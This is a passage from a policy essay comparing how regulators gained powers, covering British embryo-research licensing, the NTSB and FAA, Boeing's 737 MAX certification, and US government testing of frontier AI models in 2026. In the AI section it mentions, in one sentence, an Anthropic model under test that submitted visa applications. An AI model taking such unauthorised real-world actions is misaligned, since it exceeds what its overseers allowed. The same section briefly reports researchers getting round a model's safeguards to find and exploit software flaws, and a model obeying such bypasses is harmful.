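### Licences with no legal force

The MRC and the Royal College founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985, according to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, an archive catalogue. It gave one kind of licence to clinics offering IVF and another to researchers working with human eggs, sperm and embryos. Centres applied with specific research proposals, and members of the authority normally visited them before deciding.

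The voluntary licensing body was small. Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, puts its first-year cost at £82,000. It worked from the MRC's premises, and in early 1988 its reports listed 15 British centres doing embryo research.

The authority built its rules on existing principles. The Archbishop of York, who had sat on the MRC's ethics committee since before Louise Brown's birth, described their origin in a Lords debate (Hansard, 1988). The committee had settled on two principles: researchers should not grow embryos beyond the stage at which they would implant in the womb, and the research should have a broadly therapeutic aim. The voluntary guidelines adopted Warnock's 14-day limit, which made the first principle more exact.

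Researchers had little reason to break the 14-day limit. Lord Rea, a doctor, told the same debate that nobody had kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than eight or nine days. The scientists' compliance is therefore weak evidence that voluntary rules work when obeying them is expensive. Mine owners in the 1930s were a harder test, because most of them had to buy rock dust to comply.

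It is less clear how strict the authority was with clinics. The archive catalogue mentions a 1999 agreement to destroy unsuccessful applications, which would mean the authority rejected some applicants, but parts of the entry seem to describe a different collection. A clinic that disagreed with a decision could lawfully carry on without a licence.

The authority instead had powerful sponsors. The MRC funded embryo research, so it could presumably refuse money to a scientist who ignored the guidelines, and a doctor would not have wanted to fall out with the Royal College. The greatest threat came from Parliament. After the vote on Powell's bill, every researcher knew that one scandal might be enough to make their work a crime.

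The arrangement also had a conflict of interest. The MRC paid for embryo research, helped run the body that licensed it, and in 1985 assigned a staff member to help scientists lobby against Powell's bill. The authority had a lay chairman, Dame Mary Donaldson, which may have lessened the problem. But anyone who thought the research was wrong had good reason to doubt that its main funder would police it impartially.

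### What the statutory authority inherited

The government consulted on a statutory authority in December 1986. About 70 percent of respondents, including the Voluntary Licensing Authority, wanted an independent licensing body, and only 3 percent preferred voluntary control. In November 1987 ministers accepted Warnock's main recommendation and promised to legislate before the next election (Hansard, 1987). According to Braude, the authority renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority at the end of 1988, publicly signalling that it expected to be replaced.

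Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) took over in 1991 and has held data on every licensed treatment since 1 August that year, according to *Why uterine transplantation requires us to rethink the role of the pre-conception*.

| | Voluntary authority (1985) | Statutory authority (1991) |
|---|---|---|
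| Created by | The MRC and the Royal College | Parliament |
| Covered | IVF and embryo research | These, and other treatments using donated sperm or eggs |
| Limit on embryo research | 14 days, by guideline | 14 days, by law |
| Working without a licence | Lawful | A crime |

The HFEA inherited the interim body's working method and rules more than its leaders. Donaldson still chaired the interim body for its sixth report in 1991, which Wellcome Collection's *Interim Licensing Authority for Human In Vitro Fertilisation and Embryology* lists, but Professor Colin Campbell chaired the new authority. The HFEA continued to license each centre individually, visit centres and require a therapeutic purpose. It also kept a public record, as the interim body had done by publishing a report on all the research it licensed from 1985 to 1989. Earl Jellicoe, the MRC's chairman, said the voluntary authority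 had laid "very firm foundations" for its successor. The MRC had founded that body, but the Duke of Norfolk, who opposed embryo research, also called its self-regulation "very genuine".

According to its first annual report, the HFEA refused licences to four of the 157 centres that applied, two clinics and two research projects, because their standards fell too far short of its codes (The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992)). It gave others provisional licences and required them to fix less serious problems. It also closed a clinic that was using fresh sperm without testing the donors for HIV.

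If the voluntary authority had been a sham, there would probably have been more than four refusals. But the comparison is rough, because many of the 157 clinics probably offered only donor insemination, which the voluntary authority did not cover, and a new regulator may be reluctant to close clinics with patients in the middle of treatment. The closed clinic at least shows what legal power added, because a clinic that careless might well have ignored advice.

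Complaints of capture soon followed. In 1994 David Alton, an MP who opposed embryo research, proposed a motion that 31 MPs signed. Alton (1994) objected that some HFEA inspectors worked for hospitals with a financial interest in fertility treatment, and that the HFEA's rules required half its funding to come from licensing. The next year another MP asked whether drawing about 70 percent of its income from licence fees put "the gamekeeper a little too close to the poacher" (Hansard (1995)). The concern about inspectors is reasonable, though in a small specialty most people who can judge a clinic work in one. Alton's complaint that none of the authority's 21 members wanted to protect embryos from destructive experiments is much weaker evidence of capture, because Parliament had created the authority to license such experiments.

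The statute had a different flaw, which took longer to notice. The HFEA can impose a minor sanction, or it can suspend or remove a licence, which may hurt patients. HFEA's *The role of the regulator* says the authority has no "graduated ladder of enforcement" between the two, which is the middle of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The drafters of the 1990 Act had assumed that the NHS would pay for most IVF, but most clinics are now privately owned. Statutory powers had come within six years, but 35 years later, in June 2026, the authority was still telling the House of Lords that it could not impose financial penalties (HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026)).

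### Why the voluntary stage was short

Britain moved from voluntary licensing to a statutory authority in six years. The Interstate Commerce Commission waited 19 years for power over rates, and the Bureau of Mines had existed for 31 years before its inspectors gained the right to enter a mine. The British transition was also the only one of these transitions that did not need a court defeat or many deaths.

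The most important reason is that everyone expected a law. The voluntary authority described itself as temporary, asked for its own replacement, and followed a design that Warnock's committee had already published. There were few centres to bring into the new system. The people running them also wanted legislation, which is unusual for an industry facing criminal penalties. Jellicoe agreed with a colleague that the subject was too important to leave to scientists, and said that the scientists thought so too.

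They had good reason to say so. The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now In Embryo* reported at the end of 1987 that earlier votes suggested four in five MPs were hostile to embryo research. Ministers had promised a free vote between two draft clauses, one allowing research under licence and the other effectively banning it. A strict regulator was therefore the best outcome available to scientists, whereas mine owners and drug companies were usually comparing regulation with being left alone.

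Embryo research took years to regulate by statute mainly because Parliament was divided about whether it was murder, not because the government was still finding out how to regulate. A technical body could not settle that question by gaining experience. The government banned commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985, within about a year of Warnock's report, because there seemed to be a broad consensus for doing so.

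Yet the interim did change the result. From 1986 researchers worked much harder on testing IVF embryos for genetic disease before placing them in the womb. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, the pioneers of IVF, had proposed this in a 1971 grant application, which the Medical Research Council rejected. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that politics revived the idea. Powell approved of such tests and challenged scientists to show that they had projects his bill would stop. The campaigners also knew from an April 1985 poll that support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 percent if it would help to eliminate genetic diseases.

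Five days before the decisive Commons vote in 1990, a team under Robert Winston at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancies after this kind of test. Winston thought the announcement had "decisively altered" parliamentary opinion. He was not a neutral judge, but Braude also considered it a key factor.

An opponent of embryo research could fairly complain that the voluntary authority allowed the research to continue, and that the research then produced the best argument for legalising it. By 1988 more than 1,000 British families had an IVF child, and a campaign group, Progress, spoke for the field. Collingridge would have recognised a constituency forming around a technology. MPs voted freely after years of very public argument, so the outcome was not capture. But a voluntary stage favours the people allowed to keep working during it, just as a moratorium would have favoured their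 opponents.

For voluntary testing of AI models to follow the British pattern, developers would have to expect a binding law soon and fear that misbehaving would make it harsher. Those conditions would be harder to reproduce than the licensing visits.

### An American committee that remained an adviser

The United States had a respected advisory body in a neighbouring field, but no statutory successor was planned. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, on experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the committee's work was in some ways winding down by 1982 because such laboratory research had generally proved safe. Over the next two years, it agreed to review plans to put genes into people, which gave it a new purpose.

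The committee's advice could carry great weight. *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, a researcher's memoir, describes his team's effort in 1988 to place a foreign gene in a patient for the first time. The committee split, and the NIH director, James Wyngaarden, asked for unanimity. The team supplied more data, and in December the committee approved the plan 13 to 0, with one abstention. The activist Jeremy Rifkin then sued, arguing that the review had been inadequate. The NIH settled the case, and the team treated its first patient in May 1989.

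An adviser was able to hold up an eager research team for months because the NIH director chose to listen to it. Britain's voluntary authority also depended on goodwill until Parliament acted. American commissions on new medical techniques produced reports, but these did not lead to an equivalent of the HFEA.

Overseeing an experiment also takes more than approving its plan, as a 1999 gene therapy trial showed. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a genetic liver disease, which diet and drugs controlled well. He volunteered for an early trial. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* explains that it was unlikely to benefit him. Researchers gave him a corrective gene carried by a modified virus, and he died four days later after a massive immune reaction.

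Two monkeys had developed a similar pattern of fatal liver damage in earlier tests, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*. *Raising Gene Therapy for Unmet Medical Needs in Japan* adds that nobody told Gelsinger about the danger seen in primates, and that he did not meet the trial's eligibility criteria. The paper places more blame on a breach of research rules than on gene therapy itself.

The FDA already had legal power over clinical trials and did not prevent his death either, so the death is not simple evidence against advisory bodies. The failures came after the planning stage, when researchers decided whom to enrol and what to tell him. To catch them, any official, with or without enforcement powers, would have needed to see the trial's records while it was running.

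## Aviation: an accident investigator that never gained enforcement powers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States, can see almost any record it needs but cannot order anyone to act on its findings. It has worked this way since 1967, and Congress has never given it enforcement powers. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes the safety rules and can ground aircraft. The NTSB's advisory role has been permanent, though debates about the order of powers tend to treat advice as a stage before enforcement.

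### Why the investigators left the Transportation Department

The Commerce Department began investigating aircraft accidents in 1926, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. In 1967 Congress created the NTSB inside the new Transportation Department, alongside the transport regulators, so investigators might have to blame another part of their own department for a crash. In 1974 Congress moved the Board out of the department, reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from any other.

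The NTSB cannot regulate or start enforcement action, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It had 416 staff in September 2025 and a budget of $145 million, which also pays for investigating accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. Its one binding power is to decide appeals from pilots, mechanics and airlines against FAA penalties. It can therefore overturn a penalty that it finds too harsh, but it cannot overrule the FAA for being too lenient on a manufacturer.

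Its information powers are much stronger. Investigators can enter an accident site, inspect a company's records, subpoena witnesses and order autopsies. Unlike METR's investigators at OpenAI, they do not need an invitation.

The law also keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the factual evidence that investigators collect. This gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to fight over the wording of the Board's conclusions. It probably also makes some witnesses more candid, but only to a degree, because the facts they reveal may still reach a court.

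When the Board sends a recommendation to the Transportation Secretary, whose department includes the FAA, the Secretary must answer in writing within 90 days, according to the statute on govinfo. PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation's Responses to Safety Recommendations* summarises the options: the Secretary can accept all or part of the recommendation and give a timetable, or refuse and explain why. The FAA can therefore still ignore good advice, but there has to be a written record when it does. The Secretary must also report to Congress, and the Board sends the relevant committees its comments on that report.

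### How often the advice works

By August 2024, recipients had carried out 82 percent of the more than 12,700 recommendations that the NTSB had closed, a high share for a body that cannot compel anyone. Mine owners in the 1940s carried out only 35 percent of what federal inspectors recommended. The two figures cover different periods and count different things, but the NTSB has some advantages over those inspectors. It publishes its recommendations, the Transportation Department must respond to them, and the FAA can turn them into rules.

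However, the 82 percent figure excludes open recommendations, which numbered 1,143 in September 2025, including 300 in aviation. The figure is also a poor guide to recent performance. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate between 80.5 and 82.5 percent for every year from 1988 to 2008. Rates that steady look cumulative, and a cumulative rate would hide a few bad years.

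Some recommendations are cheap and easy to accept. In 2022 a missing lock ring let part of a seaplane's flight controls unscrew in the air, and the plane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its maintenance manual so that mechanics replace the ring whenever they disassemble that part. The Board closed its recommendations to the company in April 2026.

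The FAA's record is worse than the average. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that in nearly a quarter of the Board's recommendations to the FAA since 2000, the Board had either judged the FAA's action unacceptable or issued a new recommendation after another crash. In 2025 the Board closed 15 recommendations to the FAA, nine as acceptable and six as unacceptable, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. It was dissatisfied with the FAA's response to another 60 that remained open.

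In one of the six, the Board called for a single set of national standards for all commercial air tours, because some operate under an exception with lighter oversight. The FAA answered that it had extended its requirements for managing safety risks to more operators and had done enough. The Board disagreed, but closed the recommendation because the FAA planned no further action.

The FAA may be right to refuse some of the Board's recommendations. It has to consider what a rule would cost and what else its staff could be doing, whereas the Board can recommend whatever would have prevented the crash. That freedom is useful in an investigator, but it means a body like the NTSB shouldn't expect the regulator to adopt everything it recommends.

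### Advice about collisions since 1969

The Board has been less successful with its advice on mid-air collisions. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that after a 1969 collision in Indiana killed 83 people, the Board asked the FAA to introduce a collision avoidance system in all civil aircraft (NTSB, 2026). The FAA brought in such a system two decades later, and only after Congress ordered it to.

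The later dispute is about a technology called ADS-B. Aircraft near busy airports must already have ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In, which receives these broadcasts and shows pilots the aircraft around them, is optional. In 2008, the Board urged the FAA to adopt ADS-B In.

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter's crew received no alert. Homendy said ADS-B In could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, and would have given the jet's pilots 59 seconds of warning instead of 19.5. These are the Board's estimates, and it found many other causes, but it is hard to dispute that the helicopter crew needed a warning. Homendy put the cost of a receiver for a small aircraft at a few hundred dollars, and American Airlines had already installed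 ADS-B In on more than 300 of its airliners.

In March 2025, after the crash, the Board made urgent recommendations about the airspace around the airport, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. Its final report, in early 2026, made 50 recommendations, 35 of them to the FAA, according to AAAE's *Hearing Report* (2026). But the trade publication The Air Current reported that the FAA would only evaluate some of these, and promised updates on all of them by the end of May 2027.

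Congress has been more receptive. On 7 December 2026, senior members of both houses announced a compromise bill that would require ADS-B In for civilian and military aircraft in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions (Associated Press, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026). They expected to include it in a year-end legislative package. If it passes, the requirement will come 18 years after the Board's 2008 recommendation, and only after another disaster.

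The Board stayed blunt throughout, even though Congress controls its budget, which gave its members some reason to be more polite. In February 2026, four of them wrote to the leaders of two House committees that an earlier bill would not implement many of the Board's recommendations, including ADS-B In (NTSB, 2026).

Having no enforcement role helps the Board stay independent. It does not certify aircraft or license airlines, so it never has to defend its own approval after a crash. It also doesn't need companies' goodwill, because it has the legal power to obtain evidence. An adviser with strong information powers can therefore stay independent of the industry and the regulator for decades. The Board is less independent of politicians, since the president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them.

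The NTSB's model depends on other bodies to act on its advice. The FAA writes the aviation rules, and Congress sometimes overrules the agency. An AI investigator with the same powers as the NTSB would be much weaker in a country with no AI regulator to receive its recommendations.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA holds nearly every power on the ladder, from inspection to emergency orders. It must certify the design of a new airliner, the manufacturer's production process and each finished aircraft (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). It can also order airlines to make repairs, and can suspend or revoke a design's certificate.

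For decades the FAA has let some of the manufacturers' own employees and consultants do part of this checking, and in 2005 it gave the companies more authority under the Organization Designation Authorization programme. A company such as Boeing selects some of its own employees to do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA gets help from engineers who know the aircraft well, but those engineers must judge their employer's work.

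In October 2018, Congress passed a law instructing the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions covered by a company's agreed procedures, according to US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX happened later that month.

### What the House committee found

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to keep control, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure, six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

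In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture.

Part of the committee's case is that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA raised important problems inside the company but failed to keep the FAA adequately informed. Business Jet Traveler reported an example from 2016 in which an employee raised concerns only within Boeing, and they did not lead to adequate design changes.

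The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). More engineers of its own might have helped the FAA when Boeing's employees kept information from it, but in these cases the agency already had the expertise and its managers overruled it. In an internal survey, 56 percent of staff in the FAA's certification service thought there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety.

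The FAA's penalties were also small. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, over problems including falsified certification records at subcontractors and tools left inside aircraft. It settled them all for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. The initial payment was about 0.015 percent of the more than $80 billion in gross profit Boeing had made during the years when most of the violations occurred. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had failed to meet some of its obligations and that the FAA had not demanded the extra money.

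The committee's report has limits. Democratic staff wrote it, and it covers delegation only at Boeing, so it cannot show whether delegation worked better at other manufacturers. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the rules themselves were inadequate. Some of the errors, such as assumptions about pilots' reaction times, could also happen at a regulator that industry had not captured. But honest error does not easily explain why FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

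The FAA did act forcefully at times. In 2013 it grounded Boeing's 787 for three and a half months after batteries caught fire. The NTSB investigated one of the fires and concluded in 2014 that Boeing's safety assessment had failed to consider the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had not noticed. So more than two years before the FAA certified the MAX, the independent adviser had found a serious weakness in how the FAA checked Boeing's work.

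### The 2020 law and its results

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each employee a manufacturer newly selects to act on the FAA's behalf. The law also requires the FAA to appoint safety advisers to oversee these employees and allows fines for supervisors who pressure them, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*. It removed the instruction to "delegate fully", though FLYING's *Briefing March 2021* (2021) pointed out that delegation continued.

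Some of the changes took years. The law called for manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. The FAA published the final rule requiring this in April 2024, more than three years after the law passed.

By then Boeing had had another serious failure. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 near Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. This was a manufacturing fault, so it is weak evidence of whether the FAA now checks designs better, but it suggests that the reforms had not fixed Boeing's quality problems.

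The FAA also remained free to reject the Board's advice about certification. The Board had asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider the risk that someone might cross the wires in an airliner's anti-skid brakes. In March 2023 the Board warned that the FAA's draft rule on safety assessments would not do this. The final rule, in August 2024, did not address the Board's concerns.

Regulators of frontier AI are likely to face the FAA's problem, because developers know their own models best. The power to refuse a model would be of little use if officials learned about its faults only from the developer's staff, or if managers overruled the officials who spotted them. The 2020 law gives the FAA a say over which company employees act on its behalf, but they still work for the company. Private assessors of AI models could have the same conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them.

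## The US government's AI testing centre: voluntary testing that became hard to refuse

The US government's AI testing centre has much weaker powers than the NTSB. Its staff cannot subpoena documents or enter a developer's offices, and nobody has to respond to their recommendations. They test the models that developers agree to provide. Yet in the summer of 2026 OpenAI held back the wide release of a new model at the government's request, although no law required it to. The centre had not gained any powers, but two weeks earlier other officials had used their own powers against a different company.

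### Three names in three years

The centre began in 2023 under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. Leading developers volunteered to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The centre signed testing agreements in 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In September 2026 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By mid-October the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

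The centre had a new name but was still testing frontier models much as it had under Biden, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, a news site about AI policy. New agreements in May 2026 covered xAI, Google and Microsoft. That month, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described them and gave no explanation.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

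In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The White House responded by drafting an executive order on government access to such models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns that it might make American companies less competitive (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026, a lobbying firm's analysis). The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

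Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave the main roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. The order required them to consult the Commerce Department but did not mention the testing centre. The NSA's director uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days' early access to a covered model.

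The administration presented this as a way to protect infrastructure without holding companies back. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cyber defences and continued American leadership among its aims. Officials contrasted it with what they considered Biden's top-down approach and said Trump worked "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) was less sure that the order was light-touch. It described the scheme as voluntary in form but pointed to the classified tests and pre-release review period, both new for the administration.

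The order's best-known sentence states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory requirement to get a licence or clearance before releasing one. Two later clauses limit how far developers can rely on that sentence. One preserves the authority agencies already had under other laws, and the other states that the order gives nobody a right to enforce in court. The disclaimer therefore meant only that this order was not a source of licensing power. Agencies could still look for that power elsewhere, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

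### Anthropic's models and the export controls

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rule covered foreign nationals living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone late that night.

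The letter reportedly came after an American company complained to senior officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and said other companies' models had it too. It also said that the US government, Britain's AI institute and others had tested Fable 5 before launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all of a model's safeguards (Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*). Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But if its account of the testing is right, Fable 5 had already been through the kind of voluntary government testing that the June order was meant to encourage.

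The testing centre seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline, and the centre's director reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Some of this rests on anonymous sources, and officials may have relied on classified tests that no journalist has seen. Still, it's hard to find a decision in this account that depended on the centre's findings.

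The legal basis was also weak. The letter relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely does not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The models' reported hacking abilities did give the department a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but that hardly explains a rule covering every foreigner in the world.

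Officials did not publish the letter or publicly explain what had prompted it. The Commerce Department often sends such private letters to companies that export computer chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) found that the letter was making other developers and their customers nervous about where the government might intervene next.

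An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

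The whole episode lasted 18 days, far too short for most lawsuits, so a legally doubtful power worked as well as a sound one. In the 1890s, delay worked against the Interstate Commerce Commission, because railways kept charging the disputed rate until a court ruled. Whichever side gets its way until the ruling has a large advantage, and it may be the only advantage that matters when AI models go out of date within months.

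### Advice with a threat behind it

While Anthropic's models were still under restrictions, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 and showed the government the model's capabilities in advance. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, treats this sequence as its main evidence that testing is "voluntary" in name only.

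OpenAI gave a milder explanation, describing the limited release as a short-term step and the best route to wide availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. It may also have shared the government's concern about hacking. But the company made its choice two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best products off the market, and that very likely played a part.

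No single office held both the expertise and the power:

| Part of government | What it did in 2026 | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing centre | Tested models that developers lent it | None |
| National Security Agency | Had the job of deciding which models the June order covers | None under the order |
| Commerce Department's leaders | Demanded licences for foreigners to use two models | Export controls, though lawyers doubt they reach this far |
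| White House staff | Argued over whether and when to reopen access | Influence over the Commerce Department |

A threat like this does not have to be very likely to work. Suppose that a government review would delay a launch by 30 days. If a developer refuses, there is a probability $p$ that officials will take its model off the market for $d$ days. Refusing costs more time on average when

$$p \times d > 30$$

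A developer that fears losing six months (180 days) should cooperate once it thinks the risk of that is greater than one in six. By this measure, Anthropic's 18 days of restrictions would not have deterred a developer, even one that was certain to face them. But on 12 June nobody knew how long the restrictions would last, and losing customers who already rely on a model probably hurts a developer more than launching late.

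The calculation also depends on cooperation being safe. Ayres and Braithwaite's tit for tat works because a firm that behaves well can expect officials to leave it alone, and a firm in trouble knows how to get out of it. Anthropic had apparently let the government test Fable 5, but that didn't prevent a worldwide restriction on the model. Officials went from friendly testing to the restriction without a warning letter or fine in between, so other developers could learn that the government was willing to act, but not what would make it act.

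Publishing the August framework would have helped. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Center for American Progress article, still listed as open questions which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. A developer in 2026 does not know what it has to show and may not know who decides, whereas the company that wanted to sell thalidomide in 1960 knew that it had to show the drug was safe and that Frances Kelsey would decide. If the decision goes against the developer, it has no established way to appeal and can only sue.

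The administration's defenders can say that it faced a new danger and used the laws it had. Mayer Brown takes roughly this view, adding that more precise controls could follow once officials know which technical features worry them. Just Security observes that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules, private one-off orders may be the only tool available. I think the episode's most useful lesson for the order of powers is that keeping the testing centre advisory did not stop the government from coercing developers. When officials became alarmed, they used a power that Congress had written for another purpose, without the standards or safeguards that a law on AI could have included.

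Some of the strongest critics still want the government to have the power to block or restrict models. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical evidence. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

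### The September accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its four commitments centre on internal controls and independent audits. They are "morally binding" rather than legally binding (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and more than a month later the administration had not explained how it would check that they were doing it.

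Five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. Its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026). It did not specify a penalty, but a company could have guessed at one from the events of June.

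The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on some, which Stan sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By 31 December each company should have formed an internal team to monitor model safety, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

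These dates make the pledges easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But they don't cover when the auditor has to finish, so a company could meet the deadline just by signing a contract. The accord is also still nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). And the companies hire the auditors themselves, which has the same weakness as letting Boeing's employees certify its aircraft.

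### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

The testing centre receives $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer puts its total for 2026 at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. The centre's British counterpart has about eight times its budget according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer. The loan probably explains most of the difference. The centre is tiny on either figure, and the computing credits for METR's investigation at OpenAI alone would have used 4 percent of its annual appropriation.

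The centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many observers think the centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. This is some evidence that an advisory body can attract talented people without having much authority, contrary to what one might expect from Wills's argument about recruitment. But the centre hasn't been able to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of the centre's parent agency was also serving as the centre's acting director.

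The centre's output is harder to judge, because in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why. The companies' own safety documents give only partial evidence. Those for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. But the centre may have reported flaws privately or under secrecy rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether three years of testing have built much capacity.

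Losing the right to publish seriously weakens an adviser. Like the testing centre, the Massachusetts railway commissioners had no power to give orders, but they could embarrass a company in front of the public and the legislature. If the centre finds a dangerous flaw now, it can tell the developer and other officials, who decide whether to act.

### Capture by industry or control by politicians?

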